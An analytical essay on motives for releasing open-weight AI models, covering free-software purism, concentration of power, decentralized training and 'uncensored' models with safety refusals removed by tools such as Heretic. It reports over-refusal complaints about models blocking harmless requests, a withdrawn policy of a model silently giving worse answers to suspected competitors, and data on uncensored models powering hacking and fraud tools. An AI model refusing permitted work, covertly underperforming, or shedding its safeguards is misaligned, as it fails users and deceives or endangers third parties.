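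When a developer patches ordinary software, most users voluntarily install the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. Old versions stay in circulation, but the developer and users mostly share the same interests. If a model can help with an attack, however, the flaw endangers other people, and the attacker has every reason to keep the old version. Models are also harder to fix, since research into their weaknesses is slow and the remedies are seldom simple. Seger and colleagues therefore expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved.

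The GNU Project insists that the freedoms be "permanent and irrevocable", because a developer who could withdraw them would still control the user. Purists want a release to be permanent because the developer then gives up control, which is much the same reason that Seger and colleagues fear it.

Purists have several replies to the worry about misuse. Stallman points out that a free license exempts nobody from the law, so a person who commits fraud with free software is still guilty of fraud. He also compares software to a pen, whose maker isn't entitled to control what people write, even though someone could use it to write an order to torture a prisoner. Members of r/LocalLLaMA said there will always be bad actors, whether or not models are available. Some added that removing models from trusted sites would create a black market, where a "random torrent" might contain anything. A contributor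 to a deepfake tool, quoted in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), felt unable to stop people from misusing it.

These replies vary in quality. There will always be bad actors, but what matters is how many more of them could do serious harm with the model than without it. The same question applies to the pen analogy, because a pen adds almost nothing to a torturer's abilities. Prosecution is a weak safeguard against an attack that kills many people, because it comes after the harm and only if the police can find the culprit. The worry about control is harder to dismiss. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers to prevent misuse, it gains power over everyone who relies on the model, even if the danger is real.

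The two sides could agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Seger and colleagues recommend withholding some models, at least at first, and Stallman thinks withholding a program wrongs nobody. He also says developers need not write features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. A purist developer could therefore decide not to train a dangerous model, or not to publish it, without giving up any principle. The main disagreement is over the alternative Seger and colleagues propose, which is to let researchers and customers use a model under the developer's supervision. Stallman would regard selling access to a model in this way as an injustice to its users.

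### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, seem to offer a compromise. They let anyone download, alter and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses, such as surveillance and crime prediction. According to *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, about 40,000 repositories had such licenses by the end of 2023, including BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licenses rule out unethical uses.

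Purists reject the compromise of licenses that restrict harmful uses. In April 2026 the FSF's licensing manager called these licenses nonfree and unethical, in a post that Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. The FSF complained that the licenses don't require developers to provide the training data or source code users need to control their computing, and that developers can still use the licenses to exercise power over users. Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* reports a related objection the FSF made a year earlier, that Meta's license gives the company powers only elected legislatures should have.

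Stallman set out most of the reasoning in 2012. He argued that a license forbidding torture would fail because its author would have to enforce it through the courts of the state doing the torturing. If every developer added their own ban, users would have to check hundreds of components before starting any job, since one might exclude meat processing and another military work. Most would give up and switch to proprietary software. He also thought that even a ban that worked would be wrong, because developers shouldn't have that power over what people do.

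Purists cannot accept restrictions on how a model is used, but people who want science to be reproducible can accept them without contradiction. The BigScience Workshop, for example, built BLOOM in the interest of open science but restricted its use in the license. The OSI's volunteers thought that BLOOM would probably meet the definition of open source AI if that license changed.

It is unclear whether the clauses prevent any harm, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* calls for more research on the question. A license is unlikely to stop an anonymous criminal, but it might stop a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The purists' claim that use restrictions don't work is therefore plausible for the worst offenders and untested for others.

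### What could change a purist's mind

Someone who supports open models for security reasons should lose interest if attackers turn out to gain more from them than defenders do. Someone who supports them to advance science should accept supervised access if it lets researchers check one another's results. In the formula from the previous section, such evidence lowers q, the person's belief that a release serves their cause.

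The 2025 blog post *stop evil* supports the goal of keeping software away from oppressive governments but predicts that license restrictions will damage open source without preventing any evil. A well-run study showing that the restrictions work might change the blogger's mind, but it wouldn't change Stallman's, because he would object to them even if they worked.

Someone who holds the rights argument would need a moral reason to make an exception. *I don't want my software to kill people* offers one by arguing that programmers who give their work away should not have to accept its use for killing. A purist would probably reply that this puts the developer back in charge of the user. Pointing to third parties, such as the victims of a scam or an attack, may be more effective. Stallman's essays are mostly about the relationship between developers and users, and leave the protection of everyone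 else to the law. A purist who believed that the law could not protect these people from a particular model would have a reason to make an exception for it.

The FSF itself is unlikely to make one. Its directors say they decided against letting members vote on its policies because people who disagreed with its mission could then take over, according to Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*. Individual purists are free to change their minds, but anyone trying to persuade them should be careful about what they ask for. A purist can agree not to publish a model without giving up any belief about users' rights, but publishing it with a list of forbidden uses would mean giving up freedom 0.

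## Why do some people release models to limit corporate or state power?

Some people release models because they expect AI to become very powerful and don't want a few companies or governments to control it. Weidmann, for example, warns about locked-in power structures. These people care less about license terms than about how many people have a capable model, and their case depends on predictions about what AI will do and who will abuse it. A free software purist, by contrast, objects to any developer's control over users, even if the developer is tiny and the program trivial.

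Some people who worry about open models also take this reason seriously. Elizabeth Seger led a 2023 paper that argued for withholding some highly capable models. She calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

### The argument in steps

The argument usually runs as follows:

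1. AI gives power to whoever has full access to it.
2. Closed models put that power in a few hands.
3. The rest of society can neither trust nor check the people who hold it.
4. Giving many people access to capable models is a check on them.
5. People who can release models should therefore do so.

Jeremy Howard, of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that called for government safety standards for developing the most capable models, and possibly licensing for their developers.

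Howard argues that someone with a model's weights can fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, while someone using it through a service like ChatGPT can do only what the company allows. Companies with the weights therefore pull further ahead, and one whose secret model handled most of what people read could shape their beliefs. Without assuming that today's AI executives are bad people, Howard worries that anyone who craves power will look for a job at these companies, or in the government departments that license them, so a well-meaning organization may not stay that way.

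Howard's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. He thinks licensing would be unnecessary and do limited harm if AI stops improving, but would give a few organizations more power than any state if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. People who favor licensing usually expect AI to become powerful too, so the argument is hard for them to dismiss. Howard also thought society had plenty of time to learn, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks too low, but faster progress makes his concern about power more urgent.

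In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Later that year, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power. The signatories included the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and people at Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, whose employers gain from open models. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how to manage and release open models. Their signatures are evidence that they support openness in general, but don't show what any of them would release.

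### Companies, governments and foreign suppliers

People who object to concentrated power may be thinking of large companies, their own government or a foreign supplier. An open model helps limit the power of each to a different extent.

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski is mainly worried about the power of companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make, writing that "good intentions are not a governance system." Konwinski also believes that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and rejects the idea of openness at all costs. The essay instead proposes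 a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on leading models without joining a private lab.

Governments already use AI to watch and control people. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes citywide face recognition, automatic removal of social media posts, and software meant to predict crimes. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later, and critics said the deal left room for surveillance of American citizens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question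 nobody's asking about AI*, called the dispute a warning shot. The dispute suggests that a company's principles do little to limit how governments use AI when a competitor will take the contract.

Open weights are an awkward remedy for this, however. They let citizens keep their conversations off a company's servers, where the government might demand them, but the government can download the same model and use it for surveillance. A company that has published its weights can't refuse the government as Anthropic did, although that refusal may not have changed what the government could do.

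Governments and public institutions worry about foreign suppliers more often than hobbyists do. Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle roughly 88% of the AI that American businesses build into their own software, and argues that open weights let a country own something it would otherwise rent. Kostanyan works at Reflection, an AI company that develops open models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code.

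A government that only wants independence might be just as satisfied with its own closed model, which wouldn't help citizens who fear that government. Open models can also create a new dependence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. American researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they can't make Chinese companies release new ones.

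### Does wide access limit power?

An open model protects its users against the company that made it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine sends the company nothing to record. The company can't raise the price of a copy they already have, and if it charges too much to host the model, another firm can host it for less (where the license allows this). Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price, so makers of closed models also have to consider what customers could pay elsewhere. The company also can't retire the model or secretly change it, as Anthropic's abandoned policy would have allowed.

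Open weights do much less to limit a company's power over everybody else. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Widder and others that even the most open releases don't democratize AI research, because it still requires privileged access to hardware on the scale of a data center. A hobbyist and a large company may have the same weights, but the company can run many thousands of copies at once and train a successor.

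Howard's own account of Google supports the critics. Google has more data than anyone else, gets more from the people who use its products, designs its own chips and runs its own data centers. It would keep all these advantages even if it published its best model. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, warns that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but mostly freed developers, and that open weights could do the same.

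Another objection is that open models come from large firms. Download figures only partly support this. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022. The share held by developers outside the top 20 has since risen from about 20% to more than half, even when the researchers credited each altered model to the developer of the original. Power seems to have spread, but the figures also cover image generators and small models that sort text, which are much cheaper to build than a leading language model. Longpre and colleagues also warn of a new concentration around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers for 15.8%. Someone who redistributes a compressed version of Qwen therefore extends Alibaba's reach while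 making people less dependent on OpenAI.

Even if wide access limits power, one more upload may add very little. The first release of a capable model gives people an option they didn't have, but once dozens of compressed copies exist, another matters only if the others disappear or if it runs on computers that can't run the others.

### Training models without a large data center

People who redistribute company models depend on companies continuing to publish them. Two startups, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, have tried to end that dependence by training models on computers scattered across the internet.

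Nous Research and Prime Intellect both describe their work as a political project. Nous Research introduced its training network, Psyche, in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* by arguing that superintelligence can't be left to "a few corporations and oligarchs". Its *Democratizing AI* adds that if only large corporations can afford to train models, the models will almost certainly follow one closed organization's idea of how an AI should behave. Prime Intellect's founding announcement (2024) says the power to shape AI's future should be "open to anyone with the ability to contribute".

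The main technical obstacle to decentralized training is communication. During training, each chip works out small corrections to the weights and shares them with all the others, normally after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years. Decentralized projects therefore let each computer work alone for longer and compress what it sends. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, computers worked for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Nous Research's method, like JPEG compression, converts the corrections into waves and keeps only the strongest. It then sends little more than whether each is positive or negative.

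If distributed training worked at a large enough scale, it would affect governments as well as companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centers as an attractive place to regulate AI because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that distributed training would change "the political economy of superintelligence", since much AI policy assumes that only a few organizations can gather enough computing power (Clark, 2025). He was writing about a Prime Intellect run that had 18 contributors at the time. Some people would welcome distributed training as a way to defeat regulation, but a person can oppose concentrated power and still want rules that apply to everyone.

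In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for leading models. If those rates continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because decentralized projects have to persuade people to contribute hardware. Judging by the volunteer science project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. They could still produce useful open models that trail the best closed ones, which would give people some protection if companies stopped releasing their own.

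The startups have acted less radically than they talk. Nous Research's first public test run, in 2024, used computers from Oracle and several other data center firms, and its network at first admitted only approved participants. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a later model, centrally. Both may have needed reliable hardware to develop a difficult technique.

Nous Research and Prime Intellect have commercial interests that make their motives harder to judge. The crypto investment firm Paradigm supplied almost all of a $50 million funding round for Nous Research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). Prime Intellect now has more than 6,000 customers, and one of its investors, Intel Capital, promotes it to companies that want to train and own their models. Nous Research still promises powerful AI for "the many rather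 than the privileged few", but its website has advertised a model from the Chinese technology giant Tencent. Both startups have told investors and customers that they are democratizing AI, so they would probably repeat the message even if their founders had stopped believing it.

Prime Intellect's original plan could also work against the aim of spreading power. It would give people a share of a model's ownership in return for computing power, code or money, so whoever had the most hardware and money could end up owning the most.

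### Could releases lead to tighter control?

Releasing a model to spread power could instead help centralize it. If a criminal group used a downloaded model to shut down several hospitals, a government that had tolerated open models would face strong pressure to license developers, police hosting sites and track powerful chips.

There were signs of pressure to restrict open models in 2026, even without a catastrophe. Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned American policymakers about powerful open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it, but an attack that killed people might change that decision.

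Howard thinks governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. They could punish people who misuse a model, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive systems, and protect places such as chemical labs. Wide access would also let many more experts look for threats and work on defenses. Howard argues that controlling the models themselves would require monitoring everyone's personal computers, because people can train models together over the internet.

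The last point can also be an argument against release. If a government could recall a dangerous model only by searching everyone's computers, people who fear state power have a good reason not to release one, since a frightened government might try. Protecting vulnerable places also takes time. Howard admits that securing every machine capable of printing dangerous DNA would be "a big job", and people could use a released model before that job was finished.

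Howard's better argument is that withholding the weights would leave most people without the tools to defend themselves against organizations that can get a model anyway. A state or a rich company can train its own, and a skilled criminal organization might steal one. This argument is persuasive if the likely attackers are powerful organizations, but much weaker if they are individuals or small groups who could do serious harm only with a model that somebody gave them.

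People can worry about both concentrated power and catastrophe. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", after the risk to humanity's existence (Fortune, 2026). Someone with Bengio's priorities might support releasing most models but oppose releasing the few that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Models that stay inside the laboratories

When Howard complained in 2023 that the public had only a narrow window onto the best models, almost anyone could at least use GPT-4. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and that OpenAI was preparing to offer a similar model to only a small set of companies. That August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)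 reported that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of a stronger model that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions for internal use.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a much larger gap in November. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Someone at Anthropic had already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

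When a company keeps its most capable model internal, nearly every reason to limit corporate power becomes stronger. The company has a clear advantage over everyone else, and if the model helps with AI research, that advantage should grow, as Howard predicted. Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones, but such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can measure, so the real gap may be much longer. Researchers also can't test the internal model, which makes the company harder to check. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a spokesperson for Anthropic agreed that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

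But the same facts weaken the case for release as a remedy. Employees want to withhold these models because nobody knows how to control them, and copying a model onto thousands of computers would make control harder. Most releasers don't have the weights to publish, so they can only spread models that are further and further behind. The news might make a redistributor angrier about the laboratories but less hopeful that another upload will make any difference, so it probably raises w and lowers q in the formula used earlier.

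An employee with access to a model's weights could change far more by leaking that one model than a redistributor could by copying hundreds. For now, the employees most alarmed about these models seem to want tighter control of them or want companies to stop training new ones.

### What would weaken the motive

Someone who releases models because companies are unaccountable should become less committed if companies become accountable. A voluntary promise is unlikely to be enough, because the company could withdraw it. In 2026 Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex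 Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The best evidence for a skeptic would be a case in which an inspector found something embarrassing, published it and forced the company to change course.

Such audits would do little for people who fear their own government, and might alarm them if officials gained access to the strongest models. These people would probably want courts and legislatures to limit what the state can do with AI. A country worried about foreign suppliers would need a reliable model of its own.

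Evidence about whether releases limit concentrated power could also change minds. If companies gained control of whole industries even though open models stayed close to the best closed ones, an opponent of concentrated power would have reason to work on competition law or a public research commons instead. Some people distrust concentrated power so deeply that no audit would reassure them, but even they should care whether releasing a model reduces it.

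Restrictions on open models could instead provoke the backlash described earlier, especially if a ban followed the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, already warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. People who release models would be less likely to see a ban as proof of this if the same law limited the models those companies keep for themselves just as strictly.

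## Why do people publish models that seldom refuse requests?

The makers of uncensored models want a capable open model that also answers nearly anything its user asks, whereas someone who wants to spread power over AI may be content with any capable open model. Most of these makers have never explained why, but two of the most influential have. Eric Hartford defended the models he was publishing in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, and later made the Dolphin family. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the German programmer who wrote the tool Heretic, spoke to NPR in May 2026. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* reported that he had died in Bhopal, India, at the age of 41.

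Between them, Hartford and Weidmann made four claims: that no single culture should set a model's values, that refusals get in the way of lawful work and play, that people should control what runs on their own computers, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. Many people hold all four, but an answer to one may not address the others.

### What Hartford conceded

Hartford accepted refusals in some settings. He thought OpenAI's choices were "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that a popular public chatbot should resist answering questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. He also acknowledged that refusals give a company legal and political protection.

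Hartford's complaint was about open models, which people can download. Many at the time had learned to hold a conversation from answers that ChatGPT wrote, so they picked up its refusals too. Hartford thought the values they inherited were those of American popular culture and law, with a progressive political slant. He offered no measurements of this. But if he was right about where the refusals came from, developers had copied these models' values more than they had chosen them.

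Hartford also openly gave several motives. He wrote that people should have uncensored models "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". One hostile commenter replied that the talk of justice was a cover for wanting erotic role-play, which Hartford had already listed as a legitimate use. That motive wouldn't make the arguments wrong, but it would help predict what someone does next, because a person who mainly wants erotic stories should lose interest in uncensored models once an ordinary one will write them.

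### A model for every group

Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model," naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He said that there is no one correct set of values for a model, and that even if there were, it needn't be OpenAI's.

A mosque or a church might want a model that refuses more than ChatGPT does, and parents might want the same for their children, so a model that answers everything is an odd fit for these groups. Hartford's argument for composability is meant to address this. He proposed that each group should add its own values to a neutral model, which has to exist first.

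Developers such as Meta had already released neutral models of a kind, called base models, which have learned to continue a text but have not been trained in how to answer questions or when to refuse. Hartford wanted a model that could already follow instructions, which would save each group a good deal of work. But his claim that without an uncensored model there is "nothing to build alignment on top of" is too strong, because people could still give a base model new values with more work.

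Such a model is also unlikely to be neutral. Hartford had tried to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and another commenter asked how he could recognize bias without introducing his own. Helping with every request is itself a policy, and many of Hartford's interest groups would reject it.

There is little evidence that people use uncensored models the way he proposed. When 10a Labs looked at what programmers build with them, the largest category was general-purpose uncensored chatbots. The firm doesn't mention any religious chatbots or party campaign assistants, though its broader categories could include some. SCB 10X in Thailand and other developers whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed built models for their own languages and cultures without setting out to remove refusals. Someone who cares most about pluralism might be persuaded to support that work instead.

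### Refusals that block lawful requests

Hartford complained that many models refused useful requests, such as helping a novelist write characters who rape, torture and murder, as some do in *Game of Thrones*. He also defended curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one.

Lee and colleagues found similar complaints among users of r/LocalLLaMA. In 26 of the 34 passages about censorship, members said that models shouldn't be censored. In the other 8, they said that uncensored models give a truer picture of people, including the dark parts. Some called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a limited model to "a dull knife that can't cut." One member thought that blocking sexual content made a model reason worse, because flirting and romance are part of how people behave.

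Members discussed role-play more often than censorship. Of 42 passages on the subject, 24 were favorable and 9 credited sexual demand with driving the technology forward. Seven were critical, and 5 of those were complaints about quality, such as the absence of another human. Members who defended erotic role-play called it an outlet and a safer alternative to pornography. One woman preferred it because she found pornography too focused on men. These are mostly users' reasons, but makers hear them often, and Hartford's WizardLM-13B-Uncensored was among the models members discussed.

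Professionals have made the same complaint about newer models. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers found that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Some critics of uncensored models accept that these models have good uses. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that they can help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research center, said the police might use one to simulate an attack.

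A model may refuse a lawful user because it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, as when it treats a scene in a novel as a threat. Its developer can fix that by making it better at telling the two apart. But a security tester who wants code that breaks into a system may send the same request, word for word, as a criminal. To help only the tester, the developer would have to find out who is asking, which a company can do with its customers but not with strangers who have downloaded the weights.

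Hartford's point about curiosity has the same weakness. It is a fair defense of the person who asks, but a published model is available to anyone, and its publisher can't pick out the people who are only curious.

### "It's my computer, it should do what I want"

Hartford argued that a model on his own machine shouldn't refuse his requests, sensible or not, because the machine belongs to him. He wrote, "I do not want it arguing with me," and compared the model to his toaster, which toasts when he wants, and his knife, which cuts what he wants.

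Hartford went further than the free software movement because he resented the refusal itself. The GNU Project accepts that a program may reject some inputs, as long as users are free to change the program.

Hartford's comparisons prove less than he wanted. Car owners put up with many rules about where they may drive, and some about how manufacturers must build the car. More importantly, owning a computer gives a person a reason to alter the model on it, but not to publish the result. To justify publishing, Hartford needs a further premise, presumably that every owner has the same right and most can't do the work themselves. But then he is supplying strangers, and their victims have a say in the matter too. He replied that the user bears all the responsibility, as with "a knife, a car, or a lighter".

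A developer could fully meet Hartford's objection by letting owners switch refusals off, but refusals would then no longer work as a safeguard in downloadable models. His objection would still apply to a model that rarely refused if its owner could not switch off every refusal.

### Distrust of the people who decide

Weidmann's central objection, as he told NPR, was that a few companies decide what is acceptable. This objection would apply even if those companies had excellent judgment about which requests to refuse.

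His fear that only the powerful would have unrestricted models is partly realistic. A laboratory that trains a model can make a version for its own staff that refuses less, and governments can press a supplier to lift its limits, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic. Uncensored open models only partly solve this problem, because they give the public unrestricted models that are still weaker than the ones the powerful can use.

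Weidmann answered the charge that criminals use such models by saying that this is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He compared them to a search engine, which also finds and processes information for good and bad purposes. The comparison seems to fail because a search engine doesn't praise a user's plan or write working code for a particular target. Some of the altered models that Hunter tested responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worried about the effect on a lonely person who had nobody else to talk to.

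A change in who makes the decisions might reduce this distrust, for example through published rules about refusals, an outside body that could overturn them, and the same limits for governments and company staff as for everyone else. Weidmann's complaint about the intellectual climate was also partly about how he wished to work, so evidence about the effects of uncensored models wouldn't refute it.

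### Are weights speech, and is a refusal censorship?

10a Labs cite Heretic by its full title, "Fully automatic censorship removal for language models". Yet neither Hartford's essay nor Weidmann's remarks to NPR make the legal argument, often associated with free speech, that publishing weights is itself a form of speech. That argument would matter most if a government tried to ban publication. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government, but it doesn't oblige Hugging Face to host a model or OpenAI to answer a question.

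People who argue that weights are speech start by comparing them to source code. A programmer who publishes code is telling other programmers how to do something, and they can read it, criticize it and learn from it. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. But nobody can read weights the way they read code. Almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model, and a government could say that it was regulating what the file does rather than any idea it expresses.

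A more promising version of the argument is based on the interest that people who read a model's answers have in getting information and hearing opinions, whoever or whatever wrote them. This covers a history of the atomic bomb or an offensive joke, but much less of what newer models can do, because a program that steals passwords isn't valuable to anyone as an opinion. Even if weights counted as speech, a government could still restrict them for a strong enough reason, as it does with fraud and threats. So the argument could make a ban harder to justify but couldn't rule one out.

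Whether a company's refusal is censorship depends on what else is available. A publisher who rejects a manuscript hasn't censored the writer, who can try another publisher. Similarly, a user whom ChatGPT refuses can write the text themselves or use another model. The complaint would be stronger if most people came to rely on a few models that all refuse the same things, which was Weidmann's worry. But by early 2026 people could choose from thousands of uncensored models, which weakens the complaint. A company that releases its weights and lets anyone alter them has an especially good answer, because its refusals are a default that users can change.

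People who make uncensored models can usually argue for them without calling refusals censorship. Hartford, for example, objects to a model that argues with its owner, and his objection would be just as strong if everyone agreed that a company is exercising its own freedom of speech when its model refuses a request.

### State censorship and refusals about weapons

The word "censorship" fits some refusals much better than others. If a Chinese developer trains a model to avoid discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square because the state forbids the subject, the state is using the company to keep citizens from learning what their government did. Restoring the answer gives people accurate history and mainly harms the government trying to hide it.

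Suppose the same model also refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. This refusal protects people outside the conversation who might otherwise die. Removing it gives users a new ability that most don't need and a few could use to kill. Someone can therefore consistently oppose the political silence on free-speech grounds and support the refusal about pathogens.

Some cases in between are hard to judge. A government may call a protest leaflet a threat to public safety, and a company may cite safety as its reason for avoiding a subject that embarrasses it. It helps to ask who would be harmed if the model answered, and whether the harm would come from people learning the information or from what someone could do with it.

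The distinction can also be used to test what a releaser wants. A person who objects only to state censorship would restore the forbidden subjects and leave the other refusals alone. Most makers of uncensored models evidently go further, because the altered models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80% of requests on matters such as fraud and physical harm. 10a Labs don't count the two kinds of refusal separately, so we can't tell from their figures how many producers were trying to undo political censorship. Chinese models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories they found, but this is weak evidence of a political motive because producers seem to choose these models for their availability.

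### What people build with uncensored models

The makers cite novelists, curious readers and researchers as people who benefit from these models. 10a Labs provides some evidence about who else does. It searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models and related terms, found 44,705 candidate projects, and narrowed these to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to such a model.

| What 10a Labs found | Applications | Share of all 1,643 |
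|---|---:|---:|
| Explicitly malicious | 411 | 25% |
| Ambiguous | 1,232 | 75% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Sexual role-play or storytelling | 92 | 6% |
| Malware generators | 9 | under 1% |
| Built on the Dolphin family | 499 | 30% |

The rows overlap, because the firm sorted the applications by purpose, by apparent intent and by the model behind them.

A quarter is a lot, and it should trouble anyone who thinks misuse is rare. But the figure is rough, because the firm relied on the same unchecked AI sorting as in its count of models. It defined "explicitly malicious" to include tools for hacking, fraud and malware, along with content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". That last category is broad enough to include distasteful but legal content. A tool described as a hacking assistant may also have honest security testers among its users.

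The count also covers applications on GitHub rather than people, so it misses anyone who publishes nothing there, such as a novelist who runs a model at home or a careful criminal. Most of the applications are obscure, averaging about seven stars each (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). The true share of malicious use could be well below or well above 25%.

Hartford's Dolphin models power almost a third of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers them by default. These applications include the two hacking tools described earlier, BLACKHATGOD and HYDRAX, both by one GitHub user. Hartford didn't write these tools, and he told his readers to "Enjoy responsibly." But he can't enforce that advice, and with models this popular he could expect some people to ignore it.

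Anecdotes also support this. According to NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to work out what explosives would destroy a Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither report shows that the model gave the person anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, or that an attack followed.

The most serious criticism is about future models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, so releasing a dangerous one could be an irreversible catastrophe. The article calls for developers to test how well safeguards resist removal before they release a model, and for legal duties on companies that run models for others. Weidmann would have agreed that safeguards are easy to remove, but he took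 this as a reason to give everyone the unrestricted version.

### Selling models that don't refuse

Those duties would fall on a growing trade. Venice.ai, the company that commissioned a version of Dolphin, runs a marketplace of 144 models, including uncensored ones and mainstream products such as Claude and Gemini. 10a Labs report that it charges $0.20 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for an uncensored role-play model. It also sells a model altered with Heretic. Venice.ai reports a 2.2% refusal rate for its Dolphin model. At least 77 GitHub projects, including a copy of the criminal chatbot WormGPT, use that model or the company's service.

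Hartford's own blog invites donations. These facts mean that the supply of uncensored models no longer depends on people who believe in them, but they don't show that anyone is insincere.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto founded in 2025, is more plainly a business. In August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Anthropic warned about the following month. Wright quotes the company's boast that the model does the hacking and testing work "other models refuse to do". Like other AI companies, Abliteration decides what is acceptable, although its limits are very different. A spokesperson said that its models won't write text depicting child sexual abuse or self-harm.

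Its website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, offers a commercial form of Hartford's composability under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Each customer writes a policy, and the service follows it to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. In one example on the site, a customer's rule blocks a request for help harassing a coworker. This arrangement could suit a hospital or a security firm that knows its own needs. It offers less protection against a customer who wants to do harm, because that customer also writes the rules.

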